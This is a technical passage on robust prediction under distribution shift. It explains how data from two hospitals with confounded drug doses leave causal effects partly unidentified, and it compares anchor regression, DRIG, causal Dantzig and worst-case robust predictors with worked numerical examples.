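This equation has the same form as the original, with coefficients β* + α and outcome noise ξ − αᵀη. The new noise has mean 0 and is independent of A, and its joint distribution with η is the same in every environment, so it satisfies all the model's assumptions. X and Y have the same values for every patient as before, so the two models imply the same training distributions.

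By definition, the new model has confounding covariance c − Σα and outcome noise variance σ² − 2αᵀc + αᵀΣα. Kostin and colleagues prove that the models of this form, one for each α orthogonal to S, are exactly the models that fit the training distributions. In the two-drug example, α = (0, a − 2) turns the true model into the one with candidate a.

The proof matches only the means, variances and covariances, since nothing else affects the risk. The substitution above shows that the models produce the same entire distribution, so skewness or other departures from normality cannot distinguish them. In the one-drug example, by contrast, the rival model fitted only because every variable was normal. That model had no confounder, so its noise had to be independent of the dose, whereas the shift model allows any joint distribution of the noise.

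### Too few instruments

The second hospital serves as an instrument, as rainfall did for the demand curve, because it shifts the first dose without otherwise affecting blood pressure. In *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) treat environments as instrumental variables in this way and show that the standard estimator then amounts to averaging X and Y within each environment and regressing the averages of Y on the averages of X. Averaging removes the confounding because η and ξ have mean zero in every environment.

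The method doesn't require X and Y to be measured in the same individuals. This helps in biology, where measuring a cell's gene activity often destroys the cell before anyone can observe how it behaves.

In the two hospitals, the average doses are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the average falls in blood pressure are 0 and 2. These averages give β₁ = 1 and no information about β₂. In general, this method determines all of β* only if the average covariates differ across environments in d linearly independent directions, which requires at least d + 1 environments. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) observe in *Causality-oriented robustness* that real prediction problems rarely meet such conditions.

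*Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation* (Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus, 2023) considers how gut bacteria or gene activity affect health. There are thousands of covariates, and researchers have far fewer antibiotics or drugs with which to shift them. If 50 drugs each shifted the activity of 10,000 genes along a single direction, at least 9,950 dimensions of β* would remain unidentified.

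Ailer and colleagues prove that an experiment with too few instruments still recovers β^S, the projection of β* onto the seen directions. However, the entries of this projection are not in general estimates of the separate coefficients. In the example, the projection is (1, 0), and its second entry is zero because nobody shifted the second dose. If the second hospital had instead raised both doses by 2 units, the data would determine only that β₁ + β₂ = 3, and the projection would be (1.5, 1.5), which is wrong for both drugs.

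A single coefficient is point-identified exactly when every vector orthogonal to S has a zero in that coefficient's position, as Pfister and Peters (2022) show in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*. When only the first dose shifts, the orthogonal vectors have the form (0, t), so β₁ is point-identified. When both doses shift together, the orthogonal vectors have the form (t, −t), so neither coefficient is point-identified.

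Pfister and Peters mainly study the case where most covariates have no effect on the outcome. Under further conditions, the solution with the fewest nonzero coefficients is then the true one, even with fewer instruments than covariates. In the two-drug example, this rule would select (1, 0), a model in which the second drug has no effect. The rule fails here because the conditions require at least as many instruments as there are covariates with an effect, but both drugs have an effect and there is only one instrument.

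### Comparing environments by their second moments

A hospital could also vary its doses at random without changing their average. Averages would then be useless as instruments, but the mean squares and mean products would still change. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, base an estimator on these changes. They simulated three covariates, one of which caused the outcome, in two environments that differed only in the variance of the covariates' noise. With 1,000 samples from each environment, they estimated the true coefficients (0, 1, 0) as (−0.04, 1.00, 0.03).

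So two environments can suffice for any number of covariates, if the second shifts them in every direction. The space S already allows for this because M includes both the mean and the variance of the shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the shifts miss some covariates, at least two models with different causal coefficients generate the same data.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, extend this estimator to any two environments, whether or not a common causal model produced them. Let G_Δ be the difference between the environments' matrices E[XXᵀ], and let Z_Δ be the difference between their vectors E[XY]. The generalized causal Dantzig is the set of all β for which

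G_Δ β = Z_Δ

These are the coefficient vectors at which the difference between the two environments' risks has a gradient of zero. If G_Δ has an inverse, there is exactly one. Otherwise G_Δ is singular, and there are either infinitely many solutions or none. Berarducci and colleagues point out that a singular matrix arises naturally when interventions reach only some of the covariates. For the two hospitals, the equations are

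4β₁ + 0β₂ = 4

0β₁ + 0β₂ = 0

and their solutions are the vectors (1, a) again. If the shift model holds, a solution always exists, because β* is one. Finding none would therefore refute the model. This would happen if, for example, the mean of X₂Y differed between the hospitals while the means of X₂² and X₁X₂ did not.

When many solutions exist in a sample, Berarducci and colleagues choose the one closest to zero, "purely for practical reasons". In the example, that solution is (1, 0), so they would estimate the second drug's effect as 0 when it is actually 2.

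Real samples can hide the problem. The sample variance of the second dose is never exactly the same at two hospitals, so the estimated G_Δ has an inverse and the software returns a single answer. But the second coefficient is close to a ratio of two sampling errors. More data shrink both errors at the same rate, so the ratio does not converge. If the noise is normal, about half of all samples would give an estimate below 0 or above 2, whether they contained ten thousand patients or ten million. The estimates would center on 1, the confounded least-squares slope.

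Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every solution of their population equations, the residuals have the same distribution in all the training environments. So we also can't find the true model by checking which solution is most stable across the hospitals. In this example, the residual variance is a² − 2a + 3 at both hospitals. It is smallest at a = 1 only because 1 is the least-squares slope, so a small residual variance is not evidence about the drug's effect.

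### Near ties between predictors

Exact equivalence differs from a more familiar problem in machine learning, where many different predictors perform almost equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains all the predictors in a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google later called a training pipeline "underspecified" if it can return any of several predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently after a shift. Changing only the random seed can produce a different predictor.

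The two-drug example separates the two problems. At the first hospital, a predictor with slopes (b₁, b₂) has a risk of

1 + (b₁ − 2)² + (b₂ − 1)²

The predictors within 5% of the best risk have slopes within 0.22 of (2, 1), and as the tolerance shrinks to zero, only (2, 1) remains. This is the best predictor at the first hospital under every causal model with coefficients (1, a). The models differ in what they predict will happen when someone changes the second dose.

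A search through the Rashomon set would therefore miss the ambiguity. Predictors that use the causal coefficients as slopes have a risk of at least 2 for every a, and 3 for the true coefficients (1, 2). None of these risks is within 5% of the best, or even within 90%. An analyst might find that all the well-performing predictors are nearly identical, but this similarity is a property of the training distribution and gives no information about a.

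Enough data can separate causal models that are nearly but not exactly tied. If a third hospital raised the second dose by 0.1 units, comparing averages from 10,000 patients at each hospital would estimate *a* with a standard error of about 0.25. With a million patients at each, the standard error would be about 0.025.

### Shifts that the model excludes

The derivation requires that environments differ only through shifts in the covariates. Suppose the second hospital, besides raising the first dose, puts its patients on a low-salt diet that lowers their blood pressure by 1 more unit. This shift acts on Y. The average fall in blood pressure is now 3 rather than 2, and the same calculation gives β₁ = 1.5. No one could detect the mistake from the records, because a model with β₁ = 1.5 and no diet fits them perfectly. A shift in the hidden confounder can distort β₁ in the same way.

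Berarducci and colleagues simulate such a case. A hidden variable affects the first covariate and the outcome, the outcome affects the second covariate, and one environment shifts all three observed variables. The generalized causal Dantzig has a single solution here, estimated at about (0.44, −0.92). The causal coefficients are (1, 0), so a unique solution need not be causal. Berarducci and colleagues describe their solution as a stable predictor, and interpret it causally only under further assumptions about what stays the same between environments.

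The method of Shen and colleagues also allows shifts in the outcome and in hidden variables. It can protect predictions against shifts that are stronger than those seen in training but of the same kinds, but it recovers causal coefficients only under stricter assumptions. Kostin and colleagues exclude shifts in the outcome and in hidden variables because their analysis depends on knowing which part of β* the data determine.

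The model also requires the covariate noise to have the same distribution everywhere. A hospital that gave all its patients the same dose would violate this, because it would remove the doctors' response to severity instead of adding a shift to it. Ailer and colleagues argue that many biological experiments leave the existing variation in place. An antibiotic, for example, changes the gut bacteria strongly and predictably, but the unobserved causes that affected them before still do.

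## Which part of the robust predictor the data fix

Records from the two hospitals do not determine the second drug's effect, but the best predictor for a third hospital may not depend on it. If the third hospital changes only the first dose, the same predictor is best under every causal model that fits the records. If it also changes the second dose, the best predictor depends on the second drug's effect. A formula for the robust predictor shows how strong this dependence is.

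### A limit on the test shift

If shifts can be arbitrarily large in every direction, any predictor whose slopes differ from the causal coefficients can have arbitrarily high risk. A useful robustness set therefore limits the shifts. Kostin and colleagues set the limit with a matrix M and include every test distribution whose shift A satisfies

E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M

This means that for every list of weights u, the mean square of uᵀA is at most uᵀMu. For the two drugs, let M have γ and γ′ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shift in the first dose then has a mean square of at most γ, and the shift in the second at most γ′. The condition also limits combinations of the two shifts. With γ = 4 and γ′ = 1, a hospital may raise every patient's first dose by 2 or every patient's second dose by 1, but not both. Doing both would raise the sum of the doses by 3, so the shift in the sum would have a mean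 square of 9, which exceeds its limit of γ + γ′ = 5.

At the new hospital, a predictor with slopes b makes the error

Y − bᵀX = (β* − b)ᵀA + (β* − b)ᵀη + ξ

The last two terms are the error the same predictor would make in the reference environment, where A = 0. They have mean 0 and are independent of A, so the mean squares add up. The part that comes from the shift is largest when E[AAᵀ] equals M, which gives

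robust risk of b = R₀(b) + (β* − b)ᵀM(β* − b)

where R₀(b) is the risk in the reference environment:

R₀(b) = (β* − b)ᵀΣ(β* − b) + 2(β* − b)ᵀc + σ²

The same extreme shift is the worst one for every b. The robust predictor is therefore just the best predictor for that one distribution, and setting the gradient to zero gives

robust predictor = β* + (M + Σ)⁻¹c

If M = 0, these are the least-squares slopes of the reference environment. As M grows in every direction, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the causal coefficients. In the one-drug example, β* is −1, Σ is 2 and c is 3, so the formula gives −1 + 3/(m + 2), which matches the best slopes found earlier.

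A robustness set of this kind depends on the causal model, because the same change in doses leads to different changes in blood pressure under different models. Much of the literature on distributionally robust optimization avoids this dependence by including every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, so the training data determine the whole set. However, Shen and colleagues point out that a set large enough to contain a strong shift in one direction also contains many shifts that nobody expects, and guarding against them all makes the predictor too cautious.

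### Only shifted directions matter

Every model that fits the training data has coefficients β* + α and confounding covariance c − Σα, for some α orthogonal to the seen directions S. Under such a model, the robust predictor is

β* + α + (M + Σ)⁻¹(c − Σα)

The terms that contain α add up to α − (M + Σ)⁻¹Σα, which equals (M + Σ)⁻¹Mα. Moving the causal coefficients by α thus moves the robust predictor by

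(M + Σ)⁻¹Mα

If Mα = 0, the robust predictor does not change. The training data fix R₀(b) for every b, because it is a risk in an environment we have observed. The causal model enters the robust risk only through the term that M multiplies, so an error in β* along any direction that does not shift at test time has no effect.

When the training shifts span all d directions, α must be zero. The causal coefficients, the robust risk and the robust predictor are then all point-identified, whatever M is. In the two-drug example, adding data from a third hospital that raised the second dose would identify all three.

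The robust predictor can also be unique when the causal model is not. Kostin and colleagues prove this for test shifts that stay within the seen directions, even if they are much stronger than the training shifts. Because α is orthogonal to those directions, Mα is zero. Every model that fits the training data therefore gives each predictor the same robust risk, so the best predictor is the same under all of them.

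If the test shifts enter unseen directions, Mα is nonzero for some α, and the data fix only a set of robust predictors. This can happen even if every covariate that shifts at test time also shifted somewhere in training. Suppose a training hospital raised both doses together and the third hospital raises only the first. The direction (1, 0) is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the robust predictor depends on how the joint effect divides between the two drugs, which the records do not determine.

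For the original two hospitals, Σ is the identity matrix, the causal coefficients are (1, a) and the confounding covariance is (1, 1 − a). With strengths γ and γ′, the robust predictor has the slopes

b₁ = 1 + 1/(1 + γ) = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ)

b₂ = a + (1 − a)/(1 + γ′) = (1 + aγ′)/(1 + γ′)

The unknown a does not appear in b₁. With no shift in the first dose, b₁ is 2, the least-squares slope. It falls to 1.5 at γ = 1 and to 1.09 at γ = 10, approaching the drug's true effect of 1.

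The second slope depends on a unless γ′ is zero. Suppose pharmacologists are confident that a lies between −3 and 3. The possible values of b₂ are then as follows.

| Strength γ′ of the shift in the second dose | b₂ if a = −3 | b₂ if a = 3 | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | −2.64 | 2.82 | 5.45 |
| No limit | −3 | 3 | 6 |

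At γ′ = 1, the best slope could be anything between −1 and 2, so the data do not determine its sign. At γ′ = 0.1, it lies within about 0.4 of the least-squares slope, although the drug's effect remains just as uncertain.

The doses in this example are uncorrelated at the first hospital. If doctors tended to prescribe the drugs together, the data would still fix the first drug's causal coefficient, but uncertainty about the second drug would make the first slope of the robust predictor uncertain too. With a correlation of 0.5 and γ = γ′ = 1, raising a by 1 would raise b₂ by 0.53 and lower b₁ by 0.13. The first slope falls because the doses carry some of the same information, so a predictor that relies more on one relies less on the other.

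### Anchor regression

When test shifts stay within the seen directions, a method can minimize the robust risk without finding β*. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. An anchor is an observed variable that influences the rest of the system without being influenced by it, such as the identity of a hospital. If the anchor only labels environments, the method picks the b that minimizes

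Σₑ wₑ Varₑ(Y − bᵀX) + λ Σₑ wₑ (Eₑ[Y − bᵀX])²

where wₑ is environment e's share of the training data, and Varₑ and Eₑ are the variance and mean within it. The tuning parameter λ sets the penalty for errors that do not average out to zero within an environment. At λ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, and the method is least squares on the pooled data. At λ = 0, it ignores differences between the environments' averages. As λ grows, it approaches the instrumental variable estimate, if there is only one.

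Now suppose that each environment adds a constant shift μₑ to the covariates, as the second hospital does. The mean error in environment e is (β* − b)ᵀμₑ, and the variance of the error is R₀(b) in all of them. The objective is therefore the robust risk for

M = λ Σₑ wₑ μₑμₑᵀ

We can compute the objective from the training data alone, although the formula for the robust risk contains β*. With equally many patients from the two hospitals, it is

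1 + (b₁ − 2)² + (b₂ − 1)² + 2λ(b₁ − 1)²

Pooled least squares gives the slopes (1.33, 1), and λ = 5 gives (1.09, 1). The second slope is 1 for every λ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the guarantee for a wider class of linear models, in which the anchor may also shift the outcome and the hidden confounders. For every b, the objective equals the largest risk of b over all shifts in the anchor's directions up to a strength set by λ. They assume the noise has the same distribution in every environment.

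Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that the guarantee still holds if the noise level varies with the anchor, but it then applies to test distributions with the average noise of the training environments. A hospital whose patients' outcomes are unusually hard to predict can have a higher risk than the guaranteed bound, even if its shift is well within the limit.

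The parameter λ scales the robustness set without changing its shape, so the set can fit poorly when large shifts are rare. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the data have shifts of 1 along the first covariate, in either direction, and 10% have shifts of 3 along the second. The mean squared shift is 0.9 along each covariate, so the robustness set is a circle. To include the rare shifts, λ must be at least 10, and the method then also guards against shifts of 3 along the first covariate, which never occurred. Londschien's variant replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst environments, here the worst tenth, and covers the rare shifts with λ = 1. The new robustness set has a better shape but still contains only shifts in directions seen in the data.

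### DRIG

Anchor regression uses only differences between averages. Shen and colleagues also use differences in variance. Their method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), minimizes

R₀(b) + λ Σₑ wₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

where Rₑ(b) is the risk of b in environment e. It requires a reference environment with the weakest shifts. In the shift model, the excess risk Rₑ(b) − R₀(b) equals (β* − b)ᵀE[AAᵀ](β* − b), where A is the shift in environment e. The objective is thus again a robust risk, now with M equal to λ times the weighted average of the matrices E[AAᵀ].

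If the environments differ only in their averages, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. But suppose the second hospital keeps the average first dose the same and adds random variation with a variance of 4 to that dose. The mean error is zero at both hospitals for every b, so the anchor penalty is zero and anchor regression's first slope stays at 1.33 for every λ. DRIG with λ = 5 still gives 1.09. Two environments can be enough for DRIG to cover every direction, as with the causal Dantzig.

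### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees concern linear models. One can also minimize DRIG's objective over nonlinear predictors, but Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that the robustness theorem does not carry over automatically. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, prove what they believe is the first such guarantee for a nonlinear setting. Their method starts by learning a representation of the covariates.

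Medical data give some idea of how much these methods help in practice. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases and tested each model on databases it was not trained on. For forecasts of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, anchor regression and a version based on decision trees reduced the squared error by about 1% to 3% on several databases. The tree-based version helped most at a Chinese children's hospital. These gains matter because, for some databases, a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many of them to match the improved model as to match the ordinary one.

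The gains also require a good choice of λ. Londschien and colleagues tried choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time, which typically gave values between 1 and 4. These values were reasonable for databases similar to the training data but too small for the most dissimilar ones.

The gains may be modest because the averages of six training databases can differ along at most five directions, while the models use 100 to 200 covariates. A children's hospital probably differs from adult hospitals in many other directions, and a larger λ doesn't protect against those differences. The databases also differ in how hard their patients' outcomes are to predict, and Londschien and colleagues found that this variation was much larger than the gains.

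### Unknown shifts and unknown models

Someone preparing a predictor for a third hospital is uncertain about both how the hospital will set the doses and how the drugs affect blood pressure. The matrix M describes only the uncertainty about the doses. For a given M, the robust risk is a maximum over shifts under one causal model. The worst-case robust risk of Kostin and colleagues takes a second maximum, over all the causal models that fit the training data.

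Different information resolves each uncertainty. If the third hospital shares its dosing records but no outcomes, we can calculate E[XXᵀ] there and subtract Σ to get the exact value of E[AAᵀ]. This removes the uncertainty about the shift, as far as risk is concerned. But if the records show a shift of mean square 1 in the second dose, the best second slope could still be anywhere between −1 and 2. A randomized trial of the second drug would determine *a* and so leave a single robust predictor for each M, but it would not show how the third hospital doses its patients.

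Raising λ would not protect against shifts in the second drug's dose. In the limit, anchor regression gives the slopes (1, 1). If the third hospital then shifts the second dose with a mean square of 1, the risk rises by (a − 1)², which is 1 if a = 2 and 16 if a = −3, whatever the value of λ. Enlarging M in the second direction does not remove the uncertainty either, because it makes the robust predictor depend more strongly on a, as the widening ranges in the table show.

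### Whether robust prediction requires the causal coefficients

The idea that a robust predictor must be causal comes from the extreme case where interventions on the covariates can be arbitrarily strong. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the causal coefficients minimize the largest risk over such interventions. In the shift model, this case is the limit as M grows in every direction. Kostin and colleagues add that such unlimited robustness is possible only if β* is known.

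For limited shifts, the causal coefficients are usually not even the best choice. In an example of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the training data follow

X = A + H + e₁

Y = X + 2H + e₂

where A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H, e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables with variance 1. At test time, A is always 1.8. The formulas above give these risks:

| Predictor | Slope | Risk in training | Risk after the shift |
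|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, λ = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.24 |
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The best slope for this shift is 1.38, with a risk of 4.24. The causal coefficient has the same risk under every shift in X, but here that risk is higher than the risk of least squares.

Still, one might need to know the causal coefficients in order to work out a better predictor. How much of them one needs follows from another way to write the robust predictor:

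(M + Σ)⁻¹(Mβ* + E[XY])

Here E[XY] is the mean in the reference environment. We choose M, and the reference data fix everything else in the formula except Mβ*. If the second dose does not shift, Mβ* does not depend on the second drug's effect. If the second hospital had instead raised both doses equally, the data would fix only the sum of the two effects. The robust predictor would still be unique, with slopes (2, 1), for any test shift that raises or lowers both doses equally. These happen to be the least-squares slopes, because the confounding of the two doses cancels in their sum.

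The formula also supports a limited version of the claim. If we know the robust predictor exactly, we can solve for Mβ*. When M allows some shift in every direction, it is invertible, so any method that finds the exact robust predictor also identifies the causal coefficients β*. But when shifts are small, rough knowledge of these coefficients is enough. At γ′ = 0.01, effects of −3 and 3 give second slopes of 0.96 and 1.02, so someone who knows almost nothing about the second drug can still choose a nearly optimal predictor.

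Under shifts outside the shift model, the causal coefficients can predict poorly even when we know them exactly. In the one-drug example, suppose the severity H of patients at a new hospital includes an extra independent shift with mean square t. The causal slope then has risk 10 + 9t, and the least-squares slope has risk 5.5 + 2.25t. The causal slope is worse at every t, and the gap widens as t grows. The least-squares slope does better because severity affects both the dose and the stay, and it uses the dose as a clue to severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted a hidden confounder in another model.

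Shifts in the outcome can also make a noncausal slope the robust one. In the earlier example, the second hospital's higher doses came with a low-salt diet, which made the first drug's effect look like 1.5 rather than 1. As λ grows, anchor regression and DRIG both approach this slope of 1.5. If a third hospital makes both changes ten times as large, with 20 more units of the drug and a diet that lowers blood pressure by 10 units, blood pressure falls by 30 units on average. The slope of 1.5 predicts this exactly, while the causal slope is off by 10, which adds 100 to the risk. The causal slope predicts better if the third hospital raises the dose without the diet, but the training data contain no shift in that direction.

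Berarducci and colleagues go further and do without a causal model. From two environments with finite second moments, they define a set of test distributions by limiting the joint second moments of X and Y. They prove that the largest risk of b over this set is

½R₊(b) + ½γR_Δ⁺(b)

where R₊ is the sum of the two training risks, and γ is now their tuning parameter. The term R_Δ⁺ penalizes the distance from any solution of their generalized causal Dantzig equations, which for the two hospitals are the vectors (1, a). They prove that it does not matter which solution one uses. In this example the term is 4(b₁ − 1)², which does not contain a. Choosing the solution closest to zero gave a badly wrong estimate of the second drug's effect, but it does no harm to the predictor.

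This result separates robust prediction from causal estimation, but someone must still judge whether the third hospital belongs to the set. Dosing records can rule this out, for example if the second dose varies more than it did in training, but they cannot confirm it because the set also limits the outcomes. Any reason to expect that the hospital belongs must come from knowing what will change there and what those changes will affect.

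## Choosing one predictor from the set

If the third hospital may shift both doses with strength 1, and the second drug's effect *a* lies within the pharmacologists' limits of −3 and 3, the second slope of the robust predictor could be anything from −1 to 2. The hospital still has to install one predictor. Kostin and colleagues pick the one with the best guarantee under the least favorable model. Other rules from decision theory lead to different choices, and we could not decide which rule to use by collecting more records from the first two hospitals.

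### The worst-case robust risk

A predictor's worst-case robust risk is its largest robust risk over all causal models in the identified set. The worst-case robust predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case robust risk.

If test shifts can enter unseen directions and nothing limits the unidentified coefficients, every predictor has an infinite worst-case robust risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the vector β* has length at most C. The data fix β^S, its part in the seen directions, so its part in the unseen directions has length at most

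K = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²)

For the two drugs, β^S is (1, 0), and a limit of 3 on the size of *a* corresponds to C = √10. The training data cannot determine this limit, so it needs a justification from outside the data.

The limit on test shifts also has two parts:

M = γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ

M_seen allows shifts only in the seen directions. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unseen directions in which the test distribution may shift, and γ and γ′ are the strengths of the two kinds of shift. Kostin and colleagues prove that the worst-case robust risk of b is then

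R₀(b) + γ(β^S − b)ᵀM_seen(β^S − b) + γ′(K + ‖Rᵀb‖)²

Anchor regression and DRIG already minimize the first two terms, which are the loss in the reference environment and a penalty for departing from the identified coefficients in the seen directions. The term with γ′ is new. It adds a penalty that grows with ‖Rᵀb‖, which measures how heavily the predictor relies on the unseen directions.

For the two drugs the formula becomes

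1 + (b₁ − 2)² + (b₂ − 1)² + γ(b₁ − 1)² + γ′(3 + |b₂|)²

The last term comes from the error that a shift in the second dose adds. If that dose rises by one unit, blood pressure falls by *a* but the prediction changes by b₂, so the added error is a − b₂. If b₂ is 0.5, the least favorable effect is −3, which is 3.5 away from b₂. For any b₂, the largest distance is 3 + |b₂|. With several unseen directions, the least favorable coefficients have the full length K and point in the opposite direction to the predictor's coefficients.

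The theorem covers only matrices M that split in this way. It leaves out the earlier case where a training hospital raised both doses together and the third hospital raises only the first, because that shift is partly seen and partly unseen. We could use a larger M that splits, such as the identity matrix, but the robustness set would then also contain hospitals that raise only the second dose, and the predictor would be more conservative than necessary.

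### Ignoring the unseen directions

With γ = γ′ = 1, the terms that contain b₁ are smallest at b₁ = 1.5, where they add 0.5 to the risk. The terms that contain b₂, (b₂ − 1)² + (3 + |b₂|)², are smallest at b₂ = 0, where they add 10. The worst-case robust predictor is therefore (1.5, 0), with a guaranteed risk of 11.5. The least-squares slopes from the first hospital, (2, 1), have a higher guaranteed risk of 18.

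The second slope is exactly zero, rather than merely small, because the penalty has a kink there. Moving b₂ slightly above 0 lowers the reference risk at a rate of 2 per unit and raises the penalty at a rate of 6γ′. Once γ′ reaches 1/3, it doesn't pay to use the second dose at all. For weaker shifts the best second slope is

b₂ = (1 − 3γ′)/(1 + γ′)

which falls from the least-squares value of 1 to 0 as γ′ rises from 0 to 1/3.

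Kostin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. The worst-case robust predictor ignores the unseen directions that may shift whenever γ′ is at least

(κ + 1)‖RRᵀc^S‖ / K

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and c^S is the confounding covariance in the model whose unidentified part is zero. For the two drugs, κ is 1 and c^S is (1, 1), so the threshold is 2/3. This is twice the value at which the slope reaches zero, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

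A predictor can ignore a direction without dropping a covariate. If the second hospital had raised both doses together, the unseen direction would be (1, −1), and a predictor that ignores it would give both doses the same slope, so it would still use their sum. Ignoring a direction can also change the other slopes. If the two doses are correlated, we have to refit the first slope after setting the second to zero.

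The value zero comes from limiting the length of β*. This limit allows −*a* whenever it allows *a*, so the middle of the range for *a* is 0. If the pharmacologists instead believed that *a* lies between 0 and 4, the worst-case robust predictor with γ′ = 1 would have a second slope of 2, twice the least-squares slope. When unseen shifts are strong, the rule moves the slope to the middle of the possible causal effects, so the predictor ignores the dose only if that middle is zero.

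### What the best predictor can guarantee

For γ′ of at least 1/3, the smallest worst-case robust risk in the example is

2 + γ/(1 + γ) + 9γ′

If the possible shift in the first dose becomes infinitely strong, the guarantee worsens only from 11.5 to 12, whereas doubling γ′ from 1 to 2 worsens it to 20.5.

The difference arises because the records determine the effect of the first drug but not the second. As γ grows, the predictor can move its first slope to 1, the known effect of the first drug. Shifts in that dose then cause no error, and the predictor loses only the information the dose carries about the patient's condition. For the second dose, every slope is at least 3 away from one of the possible effects, so no choice of slope rules out error from shifts. The same reasoning gives the general result of Kostin and colleagues that the best achievable risk levels off in γ and grows linearly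 in γ′, with slope K² once the predictor ignores the unseen directions.

No method can improve on this limit, even with unlimited data from the same environments, if we judge it by its worst case.

Anchor regression tuned to γ = 1 has slopes (1.5, 1). It handles the first dose as well as possible but uses the second dose as if it could never shift.

| Strength γ′ of the unseen shift | Second slope of the worst-case robust predictor | Its guaranteed risk | Guaranteed risk of anchor regression | Guaranteed risk of least squares |
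|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.95 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.83 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 92.5 | 161.5 | 162 |

Anchor regression is optimal when there are no unseen shifts and nearly optimal when they are tiny. For larger shifts, its advantage over least squares stays at 0.5, and both fall further behind the worst-case robust predictor. Each extra unit of γ′ raises the risk of each by (3 + 1)² = 16, compared with 9 for a predictor that ignores the second dose. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, a predictor's risk rises by (K + ‖Rᵀb‖)² per unit of γ′. They use least squares on the pooled data for comparison, which here gives slopes of (1.33, 1) and the same rate of 16.

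When the doses are correlated, anchor regression can even do worse than least squares. Suppose their correlation at the first hospital is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, including the least-squares slopes of (2, 1). To protect against the seen shift, anchor regression with γ = 1 lowers the first slope to 1.43, and it raises the second to 1.29 to make up for the lost information. Its guaranteed risk at γ′ = 1 is 19.8, compared with 18 for least squares, because the larger second slope makes it more sensitive to the unseen shift. A negative correlation would have the opposite effect.

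Kostin and colleagues also simulated the comparison, with 15 covariates and six training environments that each shifted the covariates' averages in a different direction. When the test shifts stayed within those directions, the errors of anchor regression and of their own estimator leveled off, while the error of least squares kept rising. When the test shifts also entered two unseen directions, all three errors rose linearly, but those of least squares and anchor regression rose much more steeply than that of their estimator, which came close to the theoretical limit. However, they had chosen the least favorable true coefficients, which pointed against the least-squares slopes in the unseen directions. The simulation confirms the algebra but does not show how often real systems are that unfavorable.

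### When the true model is not the worst one

The true value of *a* in the example is 2. Under that model, least squares has a robust risk of 3, while the worst-case robust predictor (1.5, 0) has a robust risk of 6.5 despite its better guarantee.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which was only that the risk would not exceed 11.5. But it raises the question of why someone who doesn't know *a* should prepare for its worst value. As Byambadalai observes about choosing policies, when the data only give bounds on the quantity one wants to maximize, one has to specify what "optimal" means.

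Some predictors are bad choices under any definition because another predictor dominates them, meaning that its robust risk is no higher for any value of *a* and is lower for at least one. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes the advice to avoid dominated options as close to universally accepted. Anchor regression's robust risk is 1.5 + (a − 1)² and that of least squares is 2 + (a − 1)², so anchor regression dominates least squares. The same comparison eliminates every predictor whose first slope is not 1.5 or whose second slope is outside the range from −1 to 2. The remaining predictors are exactly the robust predictors for the possible values of *a*.

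We could report only which predictors beat which. *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* takes this approach to policy choice, where bounds on treatment effects give a partial ranking of the policies. In the example, we would report that (1.5, 0) beats (1.5, 1) exactly when *a* is negative, that is, when the second drug raises blood pressure. The hospital would then know what the choice between the two predictors depends on, but not which one to install.

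Ordinary validation won't settle the choice either, because least squares would do best on patients held out from the first hospital's records, whatever *a* is. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) argues for judging a prediction method across all the populations that might have produced the training data and all those where people might use the method. The paper draws on the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied minimizing the largest loss and minimizing an average loss under subjective probabilities. Leonard Savage added a third criterion, minimax regret, in a 1951 review of Wald's book.

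### Minimax regret

The regret of a choice is its loss minus the loss of the best choice for someone who knows the true state of the world. Here that person knows *a* but must still guard against the same range of shifts. The minimax-regret predictor has the smallest maximum regret.

If *a* is known, the best second slope with γ = γ′ = 1 is (1 + a)/2, which gives a robust risk of 1.5 + (a − 1)²/2. A predictor with slopes (1.5, b₂) has a robust risk of 1.5 + (b₂ − 1)² + (a − b₂)². Subtracting the first risk from the second leaves a regret of

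2(b₂ − (1 + a)/2)²

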